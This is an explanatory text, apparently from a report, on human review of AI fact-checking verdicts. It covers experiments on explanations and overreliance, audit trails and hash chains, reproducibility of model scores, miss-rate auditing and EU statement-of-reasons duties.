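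*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) measured participants' decisions. The researchers, some of whom also worked on the 2024 interviews with ten fact-checkers, showed 208 English-speaking crowdworkers eight claims each from fact-checking websites. A language model with 14 billion parameters had judged each claim true or false and given its certainty as a percentage. Participants could click boxes on the same screen to open two evidence documents.

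The experiment had a 3×2×2 design, meaning that it varied three things at once. Each participant saw one of three types of explanation:

- An uncertainty explanation, produced with the CLUE method, described how agreements and conflicts in the evidence affected the model's certainty.
- A verdict explanation gave reasons for the verdict and referred to passages in the evidence.
- The control text only restated the verdict and the percentage.

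The other two factors, whether the model's verdict was right and whether its certainty was above or below 50%, varied from claim to claim. Everyone saw all the combinations, so half the verdicts were wrong, and certainty had no relation to whether a verdict was right.

For each claim, participants had up to five minutes to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. Warren and colleagues had first planned to ask participants whether the claim was true or false. But in trial sessions, people concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI because they didn't need it to answer that question. Participants also reported what they had based each decision on, and could give more than one answer.

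| | All | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the prediction when it was right | 73% | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 36% | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Used the prediction when certainty was high | 63% | 58% | 66% | 64% |
| Used the prediction when certainty was low | 47% | 46% | 50% | 44% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 64% | 55% | 57% | 83% |
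| Based the decision partly on the evidence | 68% | 65% | 71% | 68% |
| Based the decision partly on the explanation | 52% | 59% | 61% | 34% |

The type of explanation made no statistically significant difference to how often people used the prediction, whether the prediction was right or wrong. Warren and colleagues don't report a separate accuracy score, but the table has enough data to calculate a rough one. If using a right prediction and researching a wrong one both count as good decisions, 70% of decisions were good with uncertainty explanations, 68% with verdict explanations and 69% with no explanation.

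The study doesn't prove that explanations are harmless, because it was large enough to detect medium-sized effects but could have missed smaller ones. People accepted wrong predictions 4 points more often with verdict explanations than with none. If every decision is treated as independent, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a 4-point fall to a 12-point rise. The study used only eight claims, so the results may also depend on which claims were chosen.

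The percentages influenced participants, who used high-certainty predictions 16 points more often than low-certainty ones, even though certainty in this experiment was unrelated to correctness. An uncalibrated percentage could have the same effect in a newsroom.

All but three participants opened at least one document. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, between 7% and 28% of people followed links to sources. Having the documents on the same screen probably helped, though the fact-checking task may also have made people more careful. Participants with written explanations opened fewer documents, perhaps because the explanation or a single document seemed enough. Some spotted a mistake by reading both the explanation and the documents. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

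Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence is central to good decisions, though their support for this is indirect. Participants used the documents and said they relied on them, but the study had no group without documents, so it could not measure how many errors the documents prevented. Even with the evidence one click away, participants accepted more than a third of the wrong predictions.

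The findings on trust are hard to interpret because one set of figures is probably wrong. Across all participants, those who trusted the system more used its predictions more often (a correlation of 0.43), but within each of the three groups the reported correlation is negative. Combining the groups couldn't reverse the sign, because they had nearly the same average trust and used predictions about equally often.

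Professional fact-checkers might behave differently. They would want to know who published each document, but the researchers removed the sources' names to avoid bias. Some participants guessed a source's reliability from its style and use of statistics, and a document could seem credible just because it contained figures. A fact-checker can also phone the council or look for a missing register, and has more at stake than a crowdworker who earns £4.50 for half an hour's work. The researchers also edited the explanations for consistency, so a live system's explanations may be worse.

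### Why studies of explanations disagree

Other experiments have found larger benefits and larger harms. In the experiment mentioned earlier from *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024), written explanations helped laypeople but not journalists. According to Warren and colleagues, the laypeople detected untrustworthy articles about as accurately as journalists, but the explanations could also lead to overreliance. *Evaluating Human-Centered AI Explanations* (2024), a related study of 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists, reports that explanations made the system seem more useful, understandable and trustworthy.

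A 2025 follow-up found similar benefits in how people perceived the system but no consistent gain in accuracy, according to BIFOLD's *Effective transparency is inevitable for AI in intelligent decision support* (2025), a summary by one of the institutes involved. Explanations in sentences were the easiest to understand, but people interpreted them in more varied ways. Explanations sometimes made users overconfident, and users often still asked for the source's credibility, the publication date and more about the AI's reasoning.

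Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, studied explanations that were convincing but wrong. Warren and colleagues cite this work as evidence that fluent summaries can lead people to false conclusions. They also report its remedy of giving people contrasting information, which exposes inconsistencies and so helps them think more critically about a prediction.

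The results are mixed partly because the studies measure different things. Even within Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants rated verdict explanations as more useful than the control text (5.1 against 4.7 out of 7) but made about equally good decisions with either. The explanations that journalists rated highly in Altoe and colleagues' study may therefore have no effect on decisions.

The reviewer's starting ability also matters. A layperson who can't judge an article unaided can gain a lot from a summary of reasons, but a journalist may already know most of what the summary contains. This would explain why Schmitt and colleagues' explanations helped only laypeople, although 27 journalists are too few to rule out a modest benefit for that group.

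The studies also differ in the content of their explanations and in participants' access to evidence. Warren and colleagues suspect that their explanations did little harm because they quoted specific passages that participants could check immediately. Earlier studies used more general summaries, which give a reader less to check. The hypothesis is reasonable, but no experiment described here varied both the kind of explanation and the access to evidence.

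In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of explanation, one describing a claim's wording and the other its social context, such as who had shared it. Crowdworkers judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately when both kinds pointed to the same verdict than when they saw either kind alone. When the two conflicted, crowdworkers did no better than with no explanation. Some looked for more evidence, while others fell back on what they already believed. Reporting the conflict between the council's accounts and the news report is more honest than hiding it, but it may not lead to better decisions unless the reviewer knows how to resolve the conflict.

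Finally, some experiments can't detect overreliance. In *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, Lim and Perrault (2023) showed 180 crowdworkers twelve political headlines, each labelled true or false. Some saw only the label, and others also saw one of five explanations, including mock-ups of LIME and SHAP displays. The explanations had little effect on how often people agreed with the label but made their judgements more uniform, which Lim and Perrault interpret as reliance on the explanations. They scored agreement by comparing people's answers with whether each headline was actually true, so the score doesn't distinguish following the label from being right.

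### Balanced verifiability

Even a study that records reviewers' decisions can make a poor explanation look good. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who accepts every output is also right 90% of the time without catching any errors. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose balanced verifiability, a measure that avoids this problem.

It needs two judgements of each answer. A rater, who can be a person or a language model, first judges whether the answer is correct without seeing any justification. The same or a comparable rater then judges it with the justification. The first judgement and the truth sort the answers into four cells:

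| The answer is | Without the justification, the rater | With a good justification, the rater should | Accuracy with the justification (example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepts it | Change to rejecting it | 0.3 |
| Wrong | Rejects it | Continue to reject it | 0.7 |
| Right | Rejects it | Change to accepting it | 0.6 |
| Right | Accepts it | Continue to accept it | 0.9 |

Balanced verifiability is the average of the four accuracies, however many answers each cell contains. In this example it is (0.3 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.9) ÷ 4, or 0.625. A reviewer who accepts everything scores 0 in the two cells with wrong answers and 1 in the other two, for an average of 0.5. A reviewer who never changes a first judgement also averages 0.5, because they are always wrong in two cells and always right in the other two.

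A justification can still score well on this measure without helping the rater. Suppose a rater ignores the justification but reconsiders every answer from scratch and is right 80% of the time, whatever their first judgement was. All four accuracies are then 0.8, and so is their average. To rule this out, a test should also have some raters judge the answers a second time without a justification.

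Zhu and colleagues mostly used language models as raters, after comparing them with 19 undergraduates on 40 competition mathematics problems. With justifications, models and students agreed moderately (0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The students judged 84% of answers correctly without justifications and 81% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. When the models couldn't reason before judging, justifications raised their accuracy from 55% to 85%. This fits Schmitt and colleagues' finding that explanations helped the people who did worse without them.

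Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on five sets of questions, and the most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest balanced verifiability. The gap was largest for wrong answers. One possible reason is that a strong model's remaining errors are on harder questions, where a flaw is difficult to spot whatever explanation the model gives.

Training may be another explanation. Zhu and colleagues tested two small models at four stages of training. For one model, they looked at wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that raters had accepted without seeing a justification. When shown justifications, raters correctly judged 72% of these answers from the model before it was trained on people's preferences between answers, and 60% of those from the model afterwards. The researchers suggest that this training made all the justifications more fluent and so removed clues to the errors.

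Neither rewording justifications nor adding well-calibrated expressions of confidence helped. Zhu and colleagues had more success when they added information from outside the original justification. They compared the answer with the model's other attempts at the problem for mathematics, and used external fact-checking for factual questions.

All the tasks were mathematics or question answering, not moderation or news. A reader can check an arithmetic justification from the text alone, but checking a justification for the council claim requires outside documents. The results are a reason not to assume that a more accurate verifier's errors will be easier to catch, but they don't establish how large the effect would be for fact-checkers.

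### A test protocol for a newsroom

A newsroom can run its own experiment using claims that another organisation has already settled. The experiment needs at least three arms, each with a different version of the screen.

| Arm | What the reviewer sees for the council claim | What the arm is for |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The claim and its score of 0.20 | Shows how people treat the score alone |
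| Evidence only | The claim, the score, page 31 of the accounts and paragraph 4 of the news report | Compared with the first arm, measures the effect of the evidence |
| Evidence and explanation | All of this and the written rationale | Compared with the second arm, measures the effect of the rationale |

Without the evidence-only arm, the newsroom might credit the rationale for catching errors that reviewers found by reading the accounts. A fourth arm with no score would show whether the score itself helps. *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (2020) describes an experiment with a no-score baseline, a version with only the AI's prediction and confidence, and three versions with explanations.

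The test needs to include some wrong scores. The best source is the verifier's own past errors, because these come with the explanations it really produces. If the newsroom instead reverses correct scores by hand, the rationales have to justify verdicts the verifier never gave, and reviewers may find them unusually easy to see through, as with many in Devasier's experiment. The test should include false claims with high scores as well as true claims with low ones, since reviewers normally see only the flagged items.

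Half the predictions in Warren and colleagues' experiment were wrong. This provides plenty of data on errors but may make people more suspicious than they would be at work. A lower share of wrong predictions is more realistic but requires more claims to collect as much data on errors.

Suppose 12 reviewers each judge 60 claims, of which 12 have wrong scores. Each reviewer judges 20 claims in each arm, four of them with wrong scores. The reviewers work in three groups, and each group sees a given claim in a different arm, so that no arm gets easier claims. Each arm then has 48 decisions on wrong scores and 192 on right ones. At five minutes a claim, each reviewer needs five hours, which the newsroom could spread over two weeks.

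The participants should be the people who will use the tool, working in their usual language and search tools. They should know that some scores are wrong, but not which or how many. The organiser should block access to published fact-checks of the test claims, and keep the planted scores out of the live queue so that nobody publishes an article based on one.

For each claim, the reviewer records a verdict of true, false or undecided, and the software records the time. The main outcomes are how often reviewers accept a wrong score, how often they reject a right one, and how long they take. Undecided verdicts should be counted separately because they are neither errors nor completed decisions. Time and errors should be reported together, since an explanation can save time by discouraging people from checking. Hu and Lee report that the hate-speech moderators whom Calabrese and colleagues tested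 decided faster without becoming less accurate.

The results might look like this invented set:

| Arm | Wrong scores accepted, of 48 | Right scores rejected, of 192 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 26 | 20 | 2.0 minutes |
| Evidence only | 17 | 19 | 4.5 minutes |
| Evidence and explanation | 16 | 17 | 3.0 minutes |

Here the evidence appears to prevent errors, while the rationale mainly saves time. Saving time would be a good reason to keep the rationale, but it wouldn't show that the rationale helps reviewers catch mistakes. Even the drop from 26 to 17 accepted errors is just small enough to be due to chance. To detect a difference of 5 percentage points reliably, the newsroom would need about 1,400 decisions on wrong scores in each arm, so several organisations would have to pool their results. A small test can still reveal a serious problem, such as reviewers accepting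 nearly every wrong score.

To calculate balanced verifiability as well, the organiser needs to record each reviewer's judgement before showing the rationale. Asking for a judgement first can make reviewers less likely to follow the AI, so the organiser should use a separate set of claims for this. For some of these claims, reviewers should get a second look without a rationale. If they correct as many mistakes on those claims as on the ones with a rationale, the second look is helping them rather than the rationale.

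## Recording each flag so that it can be reconstructed

A newsroom can test reviewers on its verifier's past errors only if it has kept the verifier's inputs and outputs. It also needs them when someone disputes a flag months later, because the post, the web pages and the model may all have changed by then. An audit trail is the stored record from which someone can reconstruct a past score, flag and human decision. The system should record each step as it happens, because nobody can reliably fill in the gaps afterwards.

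### From capture to correction

The system first saves the post as it processed it, notes the time and computes a hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single character gives a different hash, so a matching hash later shows that the saved copy is intact, though not that it was accurate in the first place. The *Berkeley Protocol*, guidance from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) on using online material in investigations, explains that prosecutors must typically establish both authenticity and chain of custody. A fact-checker rarely has to satisfy a court, but it takes little effort to record which program or person captured the post and who has handled the copy since.

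The operator should also record the version of everything that shaped the decision. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) describes a record that holds the input's identifier, the model and its version, the probabilities, the threshold and the final label. The threshold matters because the same model's score of 0.20 for the council claim leads to a flag at a threshold of 0.30 but not at 0.15. The operator should save the full text of the prompt and the policy too. According to *Case as Judge* (2026), even minor changes in a policy's wording can alter moderation decisions on unchanged content.

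For the search, the system stores the queries, the places searched and every document returned, including the ones it rejected. *Brain API* (2026), which presents a system for controlling what AI agents may do, compares two kinds of record using six questions that an auditor might ask after a decision. An ordinary log, with one proposal and one verdict, held enough information to answer two of them, while a record that also kept the rejected alternatives held enough to answer all six. The questions come from the same paper that proposes the fuller record, so the comparison favours that record. But the missing information would also matter in fact-checking. If the record lists only the accounts and the news report, nobody can tell whether the search missed the council's register of contracts or found it and rejected it, and those two faults need different repairs.

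Each document needs a saved copy as well as a link. The Digital Preservation Coalition's *Completed Investigations Based on Open Source Intelligence Sources* (2019) lists the web and social media content behind fact-checks of conflicts as material at risk, partly because no institution is responsible for preserving it. A public web archive helps, but the operator should also keep its own hashes. *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019) warns that a hash made when an archive collects a page isn't expected to match one made when a reader later opens the archived page. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of tampering. The paper also recommends keeping hashes in independent archives, since someone who compromised an archive could probably change its hashes too.

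The system should store the score both before and after calibration. Suppose the verifier's raw score for the council claim was 0.11, and temperature scaling at 1.5 turned it into 0.20. If the operator later changes the temperature to 2.7, the same raw score becomes 0.32, which is above the threshold. With both scores stored, an auditor can see that the verifier's output didn't change.

The entry for the explanation should include its text, the method used to generate it, the input to the explainer, and whether the system produced it before or after the score. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), for example, the model gives its decision on a post, then receives another prompt for a short explanation and exact quotations from the policy. That explanation is post-hoc, even though the same model wrote it in the same conversation. The quotations are easier to verify than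 the reasons because a program can search for them in the saved policy.

The reviewer's entry contains the decision, the reasons, the documents opened and any changes to the rationale. It should also state what happened to the post afterwards. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that a review step can record a rejection without stopping the rejected action. Similarly, a moderator's decision to restore a post could be logged while the post stays down. Appeals and corrections go in new entries and the old ones stay unchanged, because an auditor needs to know what the reviewer believed at the time.

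Here is a compact record for the council claim, with an invented ending.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Post 1042, captured 12 May, 14:05, with hash; sentence scored: "The council doubled its spending on consultants last year" |
| Versions | Verifier 3.2, prompt 14, policy 6, threshold 0.30 |
| Searches | Council website and news archive, for the council's name with "consultants" and "consultancy spending" |
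| Evidence used | A: council accounts, page 31. B: news report, paragraph 4. Copies and hashes saved |
| Evidence rejected | C: background on the last election, not relevant |
| Not found | Register of contracts |
| Scores | Raw 0.11, temperature 1.5, calibrated 0.20; probability of "not enough information" 0.15 |
| Explanation | "The accounts show a rise of 30%, not a doubling." Written after the score by a model that received the documents and the score |
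| Review | 14 May, reviewer 7: opened A only; rated False; reason: "Accounts contradict claim"; 3 minutes; post labelled |
| Appeal | 20 May: poster supplied the register, which lists agency staff; with them, spending rose from 2.5 to 4.9 million |
| Correction | 22 May, reviewer 3: rating changed to Missing context; label replaced |

The record makes the mistake easy to locate. The search had already listed the register as missing, and reviewer 7 didn't open the news report. Reading it might have prompted a call to the reporter.

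### What logs and replays can show

A log records the system's inputs and outputs. A replay runs the system again on the stored inputs to check whether it gives the same result. Neither shows why the model gave that result. For example, a verifier that doesn't use the accounts could still return 0.20 for the council claim in ten replays out of ten.

If the operator asks the model for its reasons months later, the model has no memory of the original run and writes a new explanation based on what the operator shows it. The operator can add this explanation to the file, but should date it and label it as new.

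Stored inputs let the operator test an old explanation by changing the evidence, such as the figure of 2.6 million, and rerunning the score. Because the score may vary even when the inputs stay the same, the operator should first replay the unchanged record several times. If those scores range from 0.18 to 0.22, a change to 0.21 is probably noise, but a change to 0.70 is not.

Rerunning the verifier on the saved documents tests only the verifier, while repeating the search as well tests the whole system. Repeating the search comes closer to the replicability that fact-checkers ask for, but the score might then differ only because the web has changed.

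### What breaks a replay

Web pages change or disappear, but saved copies solve most of that problem. A retired model is harder to deal with. If the operator rents the verifier and the provider withdraws it, the operator has only the log. A provider may also update a model without changing its name, so the record should include the most exact version identifier available. The operator can replay disputed and randomly chosen records one last time before a model's retirement date and store the results. An operator that runs an open model on its own machines can keep a copy of the model and the software that runs it.

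The same model can give different outputs for the same inputs. Language models normally pick each next word partly at random, and a setting called the sampling temperature (unrelated to the temperature used in calibration) controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable word. This is called greedy decoding, and in theory it should give identical answers every time.

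Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used greedy decoding and varied only the type of graphics processor, the number of processors (two or four) and the batch size (how many requests the machine handles together), which gave 12 configurations. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across them, in percentage points, for BF16 (16 bits per number) and FP32 (32 bits per number).

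| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The first two models write out long reasoning before they answer, so small differences have more chance to grow. The 9-point figure comes from AIME'24, which has only 30 mathematics problems, so each one is worth more than 3 points. Accuracy was much steadier on the 500 problems of MATH500. None of the tasks involved fact-checking, and individual answers can change even when the average stays stable.

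The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the total. One of Yuan and colleagues' examples adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.008. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.008, but adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1. FP32 gives the same answer in either order.

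A model performs a huge number of such additions, and the errors occasionally change which word is most probable. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% in one run and 46.64% in another, where "have" was slightly more probable. The case isn't typical, because the researchers chose it to show where the runs diverged. A 3-point shift in a credibility score could move a claim from 0.29 to 0.32 and remove its flag. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that such numerical variation can cause small differences in probabilities, which would affect any score calculated from them.

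A hosted model's output can vary from one minute to the next because the load on the server varies, and with it the batch size, according to the company Thinking Machines Lab (quoted in Willison, 2025). A different batch size can change the order of the additions, and therefore how the results are rounded. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls a system batch-invariant if a request gets the same output whatever other requests share its batch. Without this property, the council claim's score can depend slightly on what other customers sent at 14:06 on 12 May. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because a seed controls only the random choice of words.

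Engineers can make a model's output repeatable, but this usually takes extra computation. Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits but does the calculations in 32. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes batch-invariant software from Thinking Machines Lab, which slows the system down, and LLM-42, whose overhead depends on the share of requests that need exact repeatability. An operator could use LLM-42 to make its scores repeatable without applying it to draft summaries. A customer of a hosted model usually can't choose, so it should store the original output and use replays to test how stable the score is. If a claim originally scored 0.29 and ten replays range from 0.27 to 0.32, the reviewer should be told that the flag was partly due to chance.

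### Detecting changes to the record

An organisation accused of unfair labelling has a motive to tidy its records. A hash chain makes edits detectable by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of the next:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function, usually SHA-256. If someone changes reviewer 7's reason from "Accounts contradict claim" to something more thorough, the hashes of that entry and all later entries no longer match.

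*PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a filter for AI assistants that can see a user's screen, uses such a chain and reports gaps in its protection. The chain reveals changed or reordered entries, but the check still passes if someone cuts off the end of the log or empties it. Someone who controls the entire log can also edit an entry and recalculate every hash after it. The usual remedy is to send the latest hash and the number of entries to an outside party every day, so that the operator can't rewrite older entries undetected. But no chain can reveal that an entry was false when the system wrote it, or that the system failed to record something.

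Access rules can prevent some problems that the chain can't. Reviewers should be able to add entries but not edit them, and nobody whose decisions are in the log should administer it. Most people who study error rates need the scores and outcomes but not the poster's name. The system should also log who opens a full record, because someone might want to steal a file of people's political posts.

### Retention and the privacy cost

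Posts can reveal a person's politics, health or religion, and some people later delete theirs. A system that stores a full copy of everything it scores keeps these details and the deleted posts, mostly from people whose posts it never flagged. PerceptFence avoids this problem by logging only details of its decisions, not the text on the screen. A fact-checking operator has to keep the post and the evidence as well, because it can't replay a decision without them.

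A compromise is to store different items for different lengths of time. The operator could keep full copies of flagged posts until the appeal deadline has passed, then delete the text and keep the scores, versions and outcomes. For unflagged posts, it could keep only an identifier and a score, except for a random sample saved in full for auditing. It should draw that sample when it scores the posts, because some will later be deleted, and those may well differ from the rest.

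Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the links. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addresses a similar problem in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). It strongly discourages storing personal data in a chain as plain text. One alternative it describes is to keep the original outside the chain and put in only a keyed hash, which takes a secret key to calculate. The operator can then delete the post without breaking the chain. An ordinary hash would be weaker, because anyone who had a copy of the post, or could guess its wording, could calculate the hash and confirm that the post was in the log.

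The guidelines mainly concern blockchains that many parties share, and parts of them don't apply to a chain that one organisation controls. But the EDPB says its safeguards could be useful for any blockchain that handles personal data. Another option is to encrypt the posts and later delete the key, but PPC Land reports in *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* that, according to the guidelines, this protection lasts only until someone breaks the encryption.

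### Formats and standards

An operator that uses a common format can exchange records with other organisations and with auditors. PROV, a standard from the web standards consortium W3C, is the best-known format for describing where things came from. It has three basic classes: entities (things), activities (what happened to them) and agents (who or what was responsible). In the council record, the post, the accounts and the score are entities. Searching, scoring and reviewing are activities, and the verifier and reviewer 7 are agents. Links such as "used" and "was generated by" let an auditor work backwards from a label to page 31. PROV also allows a record to have its own history, which could show who wrote it and when.

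In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extended PROV to language models. They recorded each call to a model as an activity that uses a prompt and a particular model, with its provider and settings, and generates a response. They tried this on a 3D-printing workflow, where one bad decision by the model can affect every later layer of the object.

Fact-checking also requires a record of whether evidence supports or contradicts a claim, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) observes that PROV can't directly express either relation. PROV can record that the verifier used the accounts, but an operator has to add its own link to record that the accounts contradict the claim. *LLMography* (2026) finds similar gaps in recording people's corrections and the suggestions they reject.

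ClaimReview is a format for marking up published verdicts. Fact-checkers add a short piece of code to an article so that search engines and platforms can recognise it as a fact-check. Poynter counts more than 250,000 articles tagged this way. In June 2025 Google (2025) announced that it would stop displaying ClaimReview in its search results, saying that such features were not commonly used there. The format is open, so other services can still read it, and Poynter reports that some fact-checkers use it to supply chatbots.

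*Enriching Claim Reviews* (2021) explains that ClaimReview treats a claim as a statement by an author that appears in one or more places, so a single verdict can cover several copies of the council post. Full Fact's *Basic Usage of Claim Review* notes that some details are vague, including how precise a date must be. Google's documentation suggested keeping the claim under about 75 characters. The council sentence fits, but readers can't tell which year "last year" means without an exact date. Model versions and rejected evidence belong in the internal record, and the operator can generate the ClaimReview entry from that record.

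Standards bodies are also drafting general standards for AI logging. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* summarises the international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, as a set of capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. A European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (May 2026), has sections on choosing which events to log, storage and retention, and protecting the log. Neither draft was final in June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). The European draft isn't specific to any sector, so a fact-checking organisation will still have to decide what counts as an event, for instance whether rejecting a document is one.

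### What the records reveal over time

Records settle disputes over individual flags, and a few thousand of them can show where the system fails. Suppose reviewers or appeals overturn 180 of 1,200 flags on English posts (15%) and 45 of 150 on Polish ones (30%). The verifier may be worse in Polish, the search may find fewer Polish documents, or the Polish reviewers may be stricter. The evidence fields help to tell these explanations apart. If the search found no primary source for 35 of the 45 overturned Polish flags, a far higher share than among the flags that stood, the operator should check the search first. A breakdown by topic soon leaves few flags in each group, and an error rate based on ten flags isn't worth reporting.

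Overturned flags are an incomplete list of errors, because people appeal only if they know about the label and think it worth the effort, and reviewers can uphold a wrong flag. The operator therefore needs to have a random sample of the flags that stood rechecked by reviewers who can't see the first decision.

A reviewer who never disagrees with the system may be one source of uncounted errors. If 15% of flags are wrong and the operator assigns them at random, the chance that 100 flags are all right is less than one in ten million, so a reviewer who accepted all 100 has almost certainly accepted some wrong ones. Accepting 20 in a row is weak evidence of a problem, because all 20 would be right about 4% of the time. Managers can also use the record to look for reasons why the reviewer agreed so often. Three-minute reviews with one document opened suggest haste, whereas long reviews with every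 document opened suggest another cause, perhaps a rule that makes rejecting a flag laborious. Managers should be careful about setting a target for disagreement, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting flags at random.

Stored records also let the operator check a model update before it goes live, by running the old and new versions on the same saved items and evidence. The versions are equally accurate on the items where they agree, so people need to check only the items where they differ. Suppose they disagree about 80 of 2,000 items, and the new version is right on 50 of those and the old one on 30. The new version then makes 20 fewer errors. If the two were equally good, one of them would lead by at least that much about 3% of the time.

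But the update could improve scores overall and still make them worse for a subgroup. If 18 of the 80 items are in Polish and the old version is right on 14 of them, the update has probably made Polish scores worse. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), which develops a statistical method for such checks, includes a table of results by subgroup in the record of every update, with enough detail for an outsider to recompute the verdict.

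Errors can also rise without a model update, because people start posting about new subjects. The operator can check whether this is the cause by rerunning the model on a fixed set of old items. If those results are unchanged while errors on recent posts grow, the increase comes from a change in the posts.

### Finding what the system missed

A miss is an item that the system should have flagged but didn't, so checking flagged items can't reveal any misses. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, the system caught 180 of the 200 false ones, or 90%. If the 9,330 posts it didn't flag had included 2,000 false ones instead of 20, it would have caught only 8%, but the queue of flagged posts could have been the same. Appeals don't reveal misses either, because people appeal only when their posts are flagged. User reports reveal some, but mainly among posts that attract attention.

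The operator has to check a random sample of unflagged items. Suppose auditors check 300 and find no misses. If the true miss rate among unflagged items were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.99%:

(1 − 0.0099)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the auditors check about 300 items and find no misses, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. With no misses, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 items. One miss among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. A separate assurance for each language requires a separate sample for each.

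When false posts are rare, even a 1% limit on the share of unflagged posts that are false allows the system to miss a large fraction of all false posts. One percent of the 9,330 unflagged posts is about 93. If the system missed 93 false posts and caught 180, it missed about a third of the total, and the auditors could still have found none in their sample. The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every false post they review. If they recognise only 80%, the limit rises to about 1.2%.

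Auditors can find more misses for the same work by concentrating on scores just above the threshold, but they then need to weight the results to estimate the overall miss rate. Suppose 930 of the unflagged posts score between 0.30 and 0.50, and 8,400 score higher. The auditors check 150 from each group and find six misses in the first and none in the second. The unweighted miss rate is six out of 300, or 2%, which is too high because the first group makes up half the sample but only a tenth of the unflagged posts. A 4% miss rate in the first group means about 37 misses among its 930 posts, so the best estimate for all the unflagged posts is 0.4%.

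## Reasons owed to users and regulators

The person who posted the council claim never sees the operator's audit trail. In the EU, the main law on what a platform must tell that person is the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation on how online services treat content their users publish. It has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and in full since 17 February 2024.

These duties fall on the platform that hosts the post. A fact-checking organisation that publishes an article about the council claim doesn't restrict anyone's post, so it owes the poster nothing under these rules. If the platform uses the fact-checker's rating to restrict the post, the platform owes the poster reasons.

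### What a statement of reasons must contain

Article 17, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires a hosting service to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts content for being illegal or incompatible with the service's terms. Restrictions include removing a post, disabling access to it, demoting it, stopping payments and suspending an account. The service must send the statement by the date the restriction starts, if it has the user's contact details. The duty doesn't cover deceptive high-volume commercial content, such as spam from bots.

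The statement has to give at least:

- the restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration
- "the facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision", including, where relevant, whether the service acted on a notice or on its own initiative
- any use of automated means in taking the decision, including whether they detected the content
- for allegedly illegal content, the legal ground and why it applies
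- for content that breaks the terms, the contractual ground and why it applies
- the ways to contest the decision, such as a complaint, out-of-court settlement or a court case

The reasons given to a user must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances", and they must allow the user to contest the decision effectively. A user told only that the council post broke the terms has no specific finding to dispute, but if they also learn that the decision relied on page 31 of the accounts, they can reply that the accounts list agency staff elsewhere.

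News organisations get their reasons earlier than ordinary users do. According to an answer published by the European Parliament, since August 2025 the European Media Freedom Act has required very large platforms to give media providers within its scope a statement of reasons and 24 hours to reply before restricting their content under the platform's terms. The publisher of the news report (Evidence B) could therefore defend it before a platform demoted it, while an ordinary user who repeated the report would have to complain afterwards.

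### When a label or demotion counts

| What happens to the post | Does Article 17 require a statement? |
|---|---|
| The system flags it for review and nothing else changes | No |
| The system demotes it because of its score, before anyone has reviewed it | Yes, and the statement must mention the automation |
| The platform demotes it after a fact-checker rates it False | Yes |
| The platform adds a fact-check label but leaves its reach unchanged | Unclear |
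| The platform hides it behind a warning that readers must click through | Probably, because the warning restricts its visibility |
| The platform removes it | Yes |

The table assumes the platform is applying its own terms. A platform that keeps fact-check penalties separate from strikes, as Meta does, could object that a false post doesn't break its terms. But if the terms allow the platform to demote posts rated False, doing so enforces them. The regulation's preamble also says the duty should apply whatever the reasons for the decision.

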